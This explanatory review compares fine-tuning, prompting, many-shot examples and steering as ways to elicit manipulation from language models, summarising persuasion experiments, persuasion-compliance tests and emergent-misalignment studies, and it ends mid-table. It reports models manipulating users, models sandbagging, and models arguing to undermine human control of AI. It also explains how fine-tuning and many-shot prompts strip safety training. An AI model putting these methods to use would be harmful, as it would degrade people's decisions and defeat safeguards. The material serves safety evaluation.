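# Fine-tuning versus prompting as ways to elicit manipulative behaviour from language models

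## What are the routes, and what counts as manipulation?

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies train their models to help users and to turn down harmful requests. Elicitation means getting a model to behave in a way it ordinarily does not. Safety researchers elicit manipulation to find out how much harm could result if someone else did the same. The two main methods are prompting, which changes the text given to the model before it answers, and fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training.

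If fine-tuning brings out much more manipulation than prompting does, a developer that tests only with prompts will underestimate the danger. If fine-tuning adds little, the simpler test with prompts is good enough, but anyone who can write a prompt can already elicit most of the manipulation that fine-tuning would.

### Context and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text in the model's current input, and on the weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training.

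An instruction in the prompt to argue for one side makes one-sided text more probable, but only while the instruction remains in the context. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the shift is present in every conversation, whatever the prompt.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example prompts with the desired answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Google Cloud, which sells both kinds of training for Gemini models, suggests hundreds to thousands of labelled examples for supervised tuning, but only dozens to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement learning. The scoring rule in Google's service can be a simple text match, the customer's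 own program or another language model.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Ideally, such training ends with each text x having a new probability proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p(x) is the old probability, r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose manipulative answers earn 2 points more than all others and β is 1. Their odds then rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If they made up a tenth of the model's output before training, they make up 45% afterwards, but if they were one in a million, they rise only to about seven in a million. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation explains why it is far easier to make an occasional behaviour common than to do the same with one the model hardly ever shows.

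Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so most people who fine-tune use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, giving W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. At rank 32, the default in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, B and A together hold about 262,000, one sixty-fourth as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it could cut the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 175B by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

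*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from Thinking Machines, a start-up that sells fine-tuning, compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning on open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but did worse when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they matched it even at rank 1. None of these tasks involved persuasion, but the results make it hard to dismiss a manipulation experiment merely because it used an adapter.

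### Four ways in

The simplest route is the system prompt, which is text that the deployer places before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. Any business that builds a product on a model can write one in a few sentences, without any data. But the model keeps its safety training and may refuse.

Many-shot prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains dozens or hundreds of worked examples, each a request followed by the kind of answer wanted, and the model continues the pattern. Anyone with the examples and access to a model that accepts a long enough prompt can try it. The model has to process all the examples in every new conversation, and Google Cloud lists savings on long prompts among the reasons to tune a model instead.

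A fine-tuning API is a service through which a company trains a version of its closed model on data a customer uploads. The customer can use the resulting model but never holds the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires only ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Because the company receives the training data and runs the finished model, it can inspect both and withdraw the service.

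It can also close the service, as OpenAI is doing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to do so on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

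Open weights are model parameters that a developer has released for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain them, and the developer has no say in the data or the purpose. Hosted services also let customers train open models without owning the hardware. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes Tinker, a Thinking Machines service that trains open models from Meta and Alibaba on the company's own computers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling, which customers can tune on Tinker or download in full. Google also hosts training for open models, including Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. A company that hosts training can monitor what its customers train, but customers who dislike that can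 take an open model elsewhere.

Some experiments also test activation steering for comparison. The experimenter leaves the prompt and weights unchanged but adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal signals as it runs, to push the output towards some trait.

### Honest persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. The paper defines a model's output as manipulative if the output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's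 decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation.

Their everyday example is a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise. Explaining the proven health benefits is rational persuasion, but shaming the client about their body is manipulation, even though the goal is the same and the coach may say nothing false.

The example also shows the difference between two kinds of harm. Manipulation causes what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves, even when the decision turns out well. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or behaviour. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm too. For instance, someone with a sound argument that a meal is nutritious may persuade a parent to serve it to a child with an unknown allergy.

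El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the line is much harder to draw in real conversations, where people mix evidence with pressure. Philosophers also disagree over whether manipulation has to be hidden from its target. The 2024 definition of manipulative output requires neither concealment nor intention on the model's part, so researchers can count manipulative outputs without first settling what a language model intends.

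Google DeepMind, where many of those researchers work, later turned the definition into a measurement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, look for eight cues in a model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means casting other people as outsiders or villains
- making people doubt their surroundings
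- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The eight cues leave out flattery and cherry-picked evidence, which both appear in the 2024 catalogue of persuasive mechanisms, so a model could score zero and still mislead people by choosing its facts selectively. An appeal to fear counts as a cue even when it is a fair warning about a real danger. A count of cues is therefore evidence about manipulation, but it can be too low or too high.

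### Attempts, tactics and effects

Suppose an operator tells a model to talk people into a risky investment. The model might try every time, use guilt or false urgency in one reply out of ten, and change nobody's mind. Attempts, tactics and effects on people are therefore separate things to measure, and studies differ in which they record.

Compliance is the share of conversations in which a model does what its instructions ask, instead of refusing or arguing the other side. Propensity is how often it attempts to persuade or uses manipulative tactics, successfully or not. Some studies count attempts and others count tactics. A high rate of attempts doesn't prove manipulation, because every attempt might be an honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues count tactics, and their main propensity figure is the share of replies that contain at least one of the eight cues.

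Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to the model, compared with a control group. It is the most expensive of these quantities to measure because it needs human participants. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because it includes every change of mind, whether a good argument or a guilt trip caused it. In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A study that reports only efficacy has therefore measured persuasion, not necessarily manipulation. None of these quantities measures emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions that can appear after a model learns from narrow examples of bad conduct.

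### Refusals, willingness and skill

A pretrained language model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse largely by fine-tuning. They train it on examples of declining such requests and reward answers that human or automated raters judge acceptable. This makes refusal more likely by changing the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so more training can make refusal less likely again. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2023 finding that fine-tuning easily removes current safeguards. It concludes that evaluators should estimate an upper limit on the risk by testing models whose abilities are not suppressed by safeguards.

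The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does under the best prompt found and what it does after the best fine-tuning found. Both results depend on how hard people searched. A weak prompt inflates the gap, and poor training data shrinks it or makes it negative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that there is no clear point at which an evaluator has tried hard enough, because some further improvement is always possible. Fine-tuning and prompting can also differ in how often the model complies with requests to manipulate without differing in how effective the manipulation is.

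Where fine-tuning elicits more manipulation than prompting, it may have supplied either willingness or skill. Willingness here means only the chance that the model makes a full attempt when asked, with no claim about inner motives. Skill is the ability to manipulate well. If a model can already write an effective guilt trip but refuses to, training that removes the refusal will greatly increase manipulation without teaching the model anything. If it complies but argues badly, only training that improves its arguments can make it more manipulative.

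*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) provides evidence that a little training can uncover existing skill. The researchers fine-tuned models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough for full recovery. Training on one hidden ability could even unlock others, including some behind different passwords. One would expect these results if fine-tuning makes a model willing to use skills it already has. However, the researchers built these locks for the experiment, and safety training may not hide abilities in the same way.

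The method was less dependable without good demonstrations, for instance where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. This limit may well apply to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. A model trained to imitate weaker persuaders could become less persuasive. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations if someone can score the results.

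It is hard to tell a model's willingness to manipulate from its skill at it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for separating training that brings out an existing ability from training that teaches a new one. A more practical check uses a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* contrasts prompting a helpful-only model with fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task. If the prompted helpful-only model manipulates as well as the fine-tuned one, most of the gap between the ordinary model and the fine-tuned one was probably due to willingness. This inference fails if the helpful-only model still holds back. According to the essay, helpful-only training should remove a general aversion to harm as long as it includes some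 dangerous tasks, but it is less certain to remove sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on the few tests that matter most.

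## How much manipulation does a system prompt produce?

To measure what fine-tuning adds, we need to know how much manipulation a prompt produces without it. In the largest experiment on this, Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro in its system prompt to use manipulative tactics, and 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues they looked for. When they gave it a goal but didn't mention the tactics, 8.8% did. Yet in most comparisons the two prompts changed people's minds about equally often.

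### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of country (the UK, the US and India) and subject (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 participants in total. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of similar size. In the tactics group, people chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues. In the goal-only group, the model had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read information cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.

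Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, had at least five exchanges with the model or read the cards, and then rated their view again. In the policy experiments, they considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a small bonus. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

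A language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only on that subject. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning. Nobody knows how often the tested model used such cues when it discussed funds or supplements.

The table shows the percentage of people in each group who changed their beliefs or took the offered action, calculated from the paper's counts. "Strengthened" means that people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Switched" means that people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The last column shows whether the two AI groups differed significantly in the statistical test.

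| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics | AI groups differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
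| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did. The instruction to use tactics made a detectable difference to only one of the eight outcomes in those two areas, the strengthening of existing investment preferences.

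The results differed in health, where the tactics prompt persuaded 55% of people to switch supplements, against 41% for the goal-only prompt. The goal-only prompt did no better than the cards at this, and did worse than them at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to the information it had been given. On a five-point scale, participants rated the goal-only health model 2.78 for being knowledgeable and 2.71 for being helpful, compared with 3.32 and 3.16 for the tactics version. In policy, the two versions had almost identical ratings. The tactics prompt may therefore have worked in health partly by making the model seem more knowledgeable and helpful. Without a count of manipulative cues in those conversations, it is hard to attribute the difference to manipulation.

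The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, whereas the finance cards strengthened few people's preferences, so the model looks weaker by comparison in health and stronger in finance. No group talked to a neutral AI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's covert goal from the effect of having a conversation. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit themselves or their money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

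### More manipulation without more influence

The tactics may have had an effect even though the difference wasn't significant. In the policy experiments, 49% of opponents switched sides under the tactics prompt and 46% under the goal-only prompt. With roughly 500 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true advantage of almost ten percentage points. But the tactics prompt more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, a much larger increase than any gain in persuasion.

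One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Causation could also run the other way, if the model turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

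Another possibility is that ordinary arguments produced most of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size. A model with a goal and plenty of one-sided facts may gain little more by guilt-tripping the user.

A developer can't use a count of manipulative cues to predict how many people will change their minds. Suppressing the cues would reduce process harm but could leave the model almost as persuasive. If a fine-tuned model uses guilt and false urgency three times as often as a prompted one, it may still be no better at changing minds, so a fair comparison between the two methods has to measure both how often the model uses these cues and how often people change their minds.

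### Naming a goal and naming a tactic

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and much smaller trial that separated the two kinds of instruction more directly. The trial randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden objective to steer people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. Participants considered hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones.

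In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden objective, 41.5% when it also had the added tactics, and 12.8% when it was the helpful assistant. In the financial scenarios, both manipulative assistants produced harmful shifts in about 60% of cases. The rate for the helpful assistant was far lower, though the paper reports it as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results. The control group, who talked to the helpful assistant, were also using an AI, so the hidden objective must account for most of the gap. The Google DeepMind experiments could not establish this.

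The named tactics moved people's ratings of the options somewhat further in the financial scenarios, but less far in the emotional ones. They also made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked when the assistant used the tactics, against 13.2% when it had only the objective. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful. The sample is small and nobody had real money at stake, but the result matches the policy and finance experiments on Gemini, where the goal also had a large effect and the list of tactics added little.

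Manipulation is hard to catch by reading system prompts. An instruction to recommend a particular fund looks like ordinary marketing, and many businesses will have legitimate reasons to write one. Someone who wants to influence users doesn't need to know any psychology or write anything that looks incriminating.

"Goal-only" covers quite different prompts, however. Sabour and colleagues told their assistant to influence people covertly, while Akbulut and colleagues told theirs not to deceive. An operator who left out the instruction not to deceive might get more manipulation than the 8.8% Akbulut and colleagues found. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the manipulative assistants have a hidden incentive and receive three randomly chosen tactics at every turn, of which they may use one or none.

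A goal can also change which tactics a model chooses. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with another language model playing the user. A judge model scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, including flattery. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2.

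The researchers changed the instructions for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. In one version, they put extra pressure on the model to achieve an outcome, such as steering the user to a particular option or making the user more dependent. In the other, they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. With the added pressure, DeepSeek's score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36, while its scores for fabricating facts and faking authority fell. With the benign instructions, its dependence score fell by 1.41 points and its emotional blackmail score by 1.03. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either set of instructions.

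Under the extra pressure, DeepSeek relied less on false information and more on emotional control, without any instruction to prefer one over the other. The changes are modest on a ten-point scale. Yue and colleagues treat DeepSeek's behaviour before the extra pressure as a spontaneous tendency to manipulate, but its standard prompt, like that of every model in the main test, already included a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses.

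In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) tested the effect of simply prompting a model to manipulate. They ran 480 debates, each 20 rounds long, between two language models about whether humans are the main cause of climate change. One model argued for an assigned position (human causes, natural causes or neutrality) and the other had no assigned view. In half the debates, they also prompted the first model to manipulate and persuade the other. They used GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in all four combinations.

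The added instruction had no consistent effect. Without it, the gap between the two models' ratings widened by 0.23 points on a 0–6 scale, and with it, the gap narrowed by 0.21. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Even a real narrowing would not show that the persuasion worked, because the persuader could have moved its own rating towards the other model's. The instruction gave the model a goal but no tactic, and more concrete prompts can make models more persuasive, according to the paper.

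This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main comparison measures how far the target moved towards belief in human causes, and it combines debates in which the persuader argued for that view with debates in which it argued against it. If the instruction had worked in both directions, the effects would have partly cancelled out. The models without the instruction also had a position to defend in most of the debates, so the experiment really tests the effect of adding the word "manipulate" to a role the model already has. That effect seems to be small.

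### Will the model comply?

A system prompt can't produce manipulation if the model refuses to follow it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures how often models agree to persuade people of harmful things. APE records attempts at persuasion but doesn't count manipulative tactics. No human reads the messages, so it gives no evidence of whether they persuade anyone.

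APE contains 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories:

- harmless facts
- harmless opinions, such as cake being better than pie
- controversial social and political claims
- conspiracy theories
- claims that would undermine human control of AI
- plainly harmful claims, such as that someone should join a terrorist group or commit murder

A system prompt tells the model under test to persuade a user of a claim. Another model plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, and a judge model decides whether each reply tries to change what the user believes or intends to do, whether or not it succeeds. A separate scorer identifies explicit refusals. Some replies neither refuse nor try to persuade. For instance, one model responded to a claim in favour of exploiting children by discussing how police run sting operations. Kowal and colleagues base their main results on the first reply, since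 attempts become rarer as conversations drift.

Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless claims, and most also did so for controversial claims and conspiracy theories. On the plainly harmful claims, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 tried in around 30%. GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Safety training had apparently taught several models to refuse to help with a crime without teaching them to refuse to persuade someone else to commit it.

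Developers can close this gap. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, disclosed the results to the companies, and its post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports large reductions in persuasion attempts by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) later reported rates near zero on the plainly harmful claims for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost every request, and it still attempted persuasion in 75% of the harmful cases after the researchers removed two prompt sentences that framed the task as research and urged the model to try hard.

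The amount of reasoning the model was set to do before answering also made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful claims at the low setting and about 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both. Earlier versions of Gemini Pro also varied widely between releases. All these scores are for models from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have released newer ones since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a prompt can get from today's models on extreme subjects.

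Refusals were much rarer outside the plainly harmful category. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on claims that would undermine human control. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public reimplementation of the test, includes a March 2026 run on three older models. GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion on 10% of plainly harmful claims but 98% of those about undermining control. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 3% and 93%. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest rates, at 0% and 20%. *reproducing farais study on llms* (Begmuratov, 2026), a small student project, tested four open-weight models on conspiracy theories and found attempt rates of 85–100%. Testing whether such attempts can talk people into a conspiracy theory requires experiments with human participants.

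Google DeepMind's experiments also used Gemini 3 Pro. Its readiness to comply could well make it a worst case on extreme subjects, but the experiments dealt with facial recognition, investment funds and sleeping tablets, and most models would argue one side of such questions with little resistance. In the March run, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted persuasion on at least 96% of controversial claims. An instruction to use guilt and false urgency might trigger more refusals than an instruction to persuade, but APE does not test this.

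In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the report's error bars were too wide for this to be very reassuring. The odds that someone would switch sides had more than doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the experiment had too few participants to tell whether the increase was real.

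### Simulated users and model judges

Most of these propensity figures come from tests that used language models instead of people as the user, the judge or both. Simulated users cost less than human participants and avoid exposing people to harm, but they can distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than doubled under both prompts, from 30.3% to 64.5% with the tactics prompt and from 8.8% to 22.3% with the goal-only prompt. The tactics prompt still had the higher rate. The researchers attribute the increases to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

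Unlike the human experiments, the simulated conversations included a version of the model whose only task was to help the user decide. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies. If the simulated proportions are even roughly right, giving the model a side to argue for increases manipulation more than tenfold, and naming the tactics then almost triples it.

In APE, GPT-4o refused 28% of plainly harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. GPT-4o's measured attempt rate also varied by judge, from 56% to 65% across five judges when GPT-4o simulated the user, and from 57% to 74% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

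In CogManip, the simulated user's instructions give it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model targets one of its weaknesses. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the user's resistance, but the instructions build in part of that relationship, and the same judge gives both scores after reading the same conversation. The correlation would suggest that more manipulation means more influence. The experiments with real people found otherwise, and they are much better evidence because the participants rated their own beliefs.

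The judge's instructions probably also inflate the manipulation scores. They allow the judge to count a single extra sentence of empathy as manipulation and warn it not to give zeros lightly. The judge also reads the model's reasoning, which the user never sees, so it can penalise a harmless reply for the plan behind it. After adjustment for differences in how generously the human annotators scored, the correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.459. This is clearly better than chance, but the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the judge's scores.

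Judges are most dependable on simple questions. Kowal and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages when it only had to decide whether a message was an attempt to persuade. In a separate test, they told GPT-4o how strongly to persuade and asked the judge to recover the setting. The judge was right 86% of the time with two levels and 2% with a hundred.

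Recognising a manipulative tactic is harder than recognising an attempt. Google DeepMind's judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on difficult ones. People struggled with the difficult examples too. On a small sample, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and agreed with laypeople even less. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for a few misjudged replies to explain, especially since the same judge scored both groups. A difference of two or three points between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one would be much less reliable.

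## Can many examples in the prompt do the work of fine-tuning?

A system prompt describes the behaviour an operator wants, whereas many-shot prompting demonstrates it with worked examples. When researchers used the same few dozen examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, prompting sometimes worked as well or better. But those experiments tested instruction-following, factual knowledge and artificial grammars, and none of the many-shot studies measured whether a model could manipulate a person.

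### How examples add up

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. If a prompt contains several English words with their French translations, a capable model will translate the next word too, because the examples make a translation the most probable continuation.

Some researchers describe this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a model's next reply could follow either an ordinary pattern or a manipulative one. Then:

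odds after N examples = starting odds × R^N

R is how many times more probable each example is under the manipulative pattern than under the ordinary one. If a behaviour starts at odds of one in a million and R is 2, the odds are still only about one in a thousand after 10 examples, but they are roughly even after 20 and about a thousand to one in favour after 30. A test that stopped at 10 examples would almost never detect the behaviour. In the calculation at the start, by contrast, reinforcement learning only raised a one-in-a-million behaviour to seven in a million.

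Real models gain less from each extra example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with a slightly different formula:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α discounts later examples. If α were 0.5, the imaginary model above would need about 400 examples to reach even odds. The last term, activation steering of strength m, adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so a model steered towards the behaviour needs fewer examples.

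They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with up to 128 examples. Each example paired a statement about oneself with a yes or no answer that fitted a certain persona, such as a psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian one. As examples were added, the probability of an in-character answer rose along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then suddenly. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fitting.

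Machiavellianism is the persona closest to manipulation, but the test only measured whether the model agreed with statements about itself. The experiment doesn't show that the same examples would make the model guilt-trip someone, which takes several well-judged sentences rather than a one-word agreement that it would exploit people.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula to study what safety training changes, comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to be a safe assistant. Safety training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but examples in the prompt could still bring the behaviour back. This suggests that the training mostly reduced the model's tendency to behave harmfully and left its ability to do so in place.

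### What has changed since 2024

The best-known work on large numbers of examples is Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which found that the effect of undesirable examples followed a power law up to hundreds of examples. Each time the number of examples doubled, the model's "surprise" at the unwanted answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) fell by the same proportion. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*, reports the same kind of relationship for harmless tasks. The problem therefore looked hard to fix, because the vulnerability seemed to be part of a useful ability.

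The curve now looks less inevitable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that further safety training substantially flattened it for one small Llama model, whereas the 2024 work had found that such training only shifted the curve's starting point. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026), three of four open models complied more as the share of harmful examples grew, while compliance by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed low throughout. The papers measured compliance with harmful requests or the probability of inappropriate replies, not manipulation, but they show that a result for one model may not hold for another of similar size.

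### Misbehaviour beyond the examples

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested whether filling a prompt with bad examples from one domain, such as bad investment advice, can make a model behave badly in other domains, as fine-tuning can. They gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families sets of examples, each confined to one domain, and then asked harmless questions about something else.

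With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Reasoning explicitly before answering did not reliably prevent it, and larger models were typically more susceptible.

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported rates of 2–17% with 64 examples and up to 58% with 256. The abstract of the final version reports the 16-example results instead, so the 58% is best treated as preliminary. Joining the two sets of numbers into one growth curve would also be a mistake, because rates vary so much between models and domains.

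Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. Continuing the pattern in a prompt is usually the right response, since a user who supplies examples normally wants more of the same, but when the examples are harmful, it goes against safety training. If larger models are better at following context, this could also explain why they did worse.

To test the idea, the researchers told models which side to favour. Instructions to prioritise safety reduced the misaligned answers, and instructions to prioritise the context increased them. The result fits their explanation, but it also fits others. If the examples worked by making a reckless persona more probable, an instruction to be safe would presumably make that persona less probable. The researchers' explanation is therefore less certain than the practical finding that instructions in a prompt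 can strengthen or weaken the effect of its examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning on four open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. A judge model scored replies to 2,000 ordinary chat prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil). Replies averaged 49.9 when a system prompt told the model to act evil, 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 17.5 when the prompt included eight examples of evil answers.

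This doesn't show that an instruction works better than training. The system prompt contained an explicit request for evil behaviour, but the fine-tuning data contained only flawed code. In earlier research, bad medical, financial and sports advice had caused broad misalignment more effectively than code. The eight examples differed from both the system prompt and the fine-tuning data, and eight is few for a method that often needs dozens.

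Li and colleagues also measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data, using the original model's internal signals. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts close to that data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil score. Models given the system prompt or the eight examples showed no such consistent pattern. Two models with the same average score could therefore be dangerous on different subjects, and a tester who doesn't know what a model was fine-tuned on could easily miss the prompts on which it behaves worst.

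### Personality traits by three methods

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and activation steering in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. They tried to strengthen each of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, openness and conscientiousness. A classifier judged whether the replies displayed the trait. They used two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and reported steering results only for Gemma.

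The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results. Trait shift is the change in the share of replies that showed the intended trait, where 1 means a change from none to all. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects) and GAIA (a set of practical tasks for AI assistants).

| Model and method | Trait shift | Shift without agreeableness | MMLU | GAIA |
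|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, examples | 0.69 | 0.73 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.68 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma, steering | 0.39 | 0.38 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama, examples | 0.65 | 0.73 | −2 | −2 |
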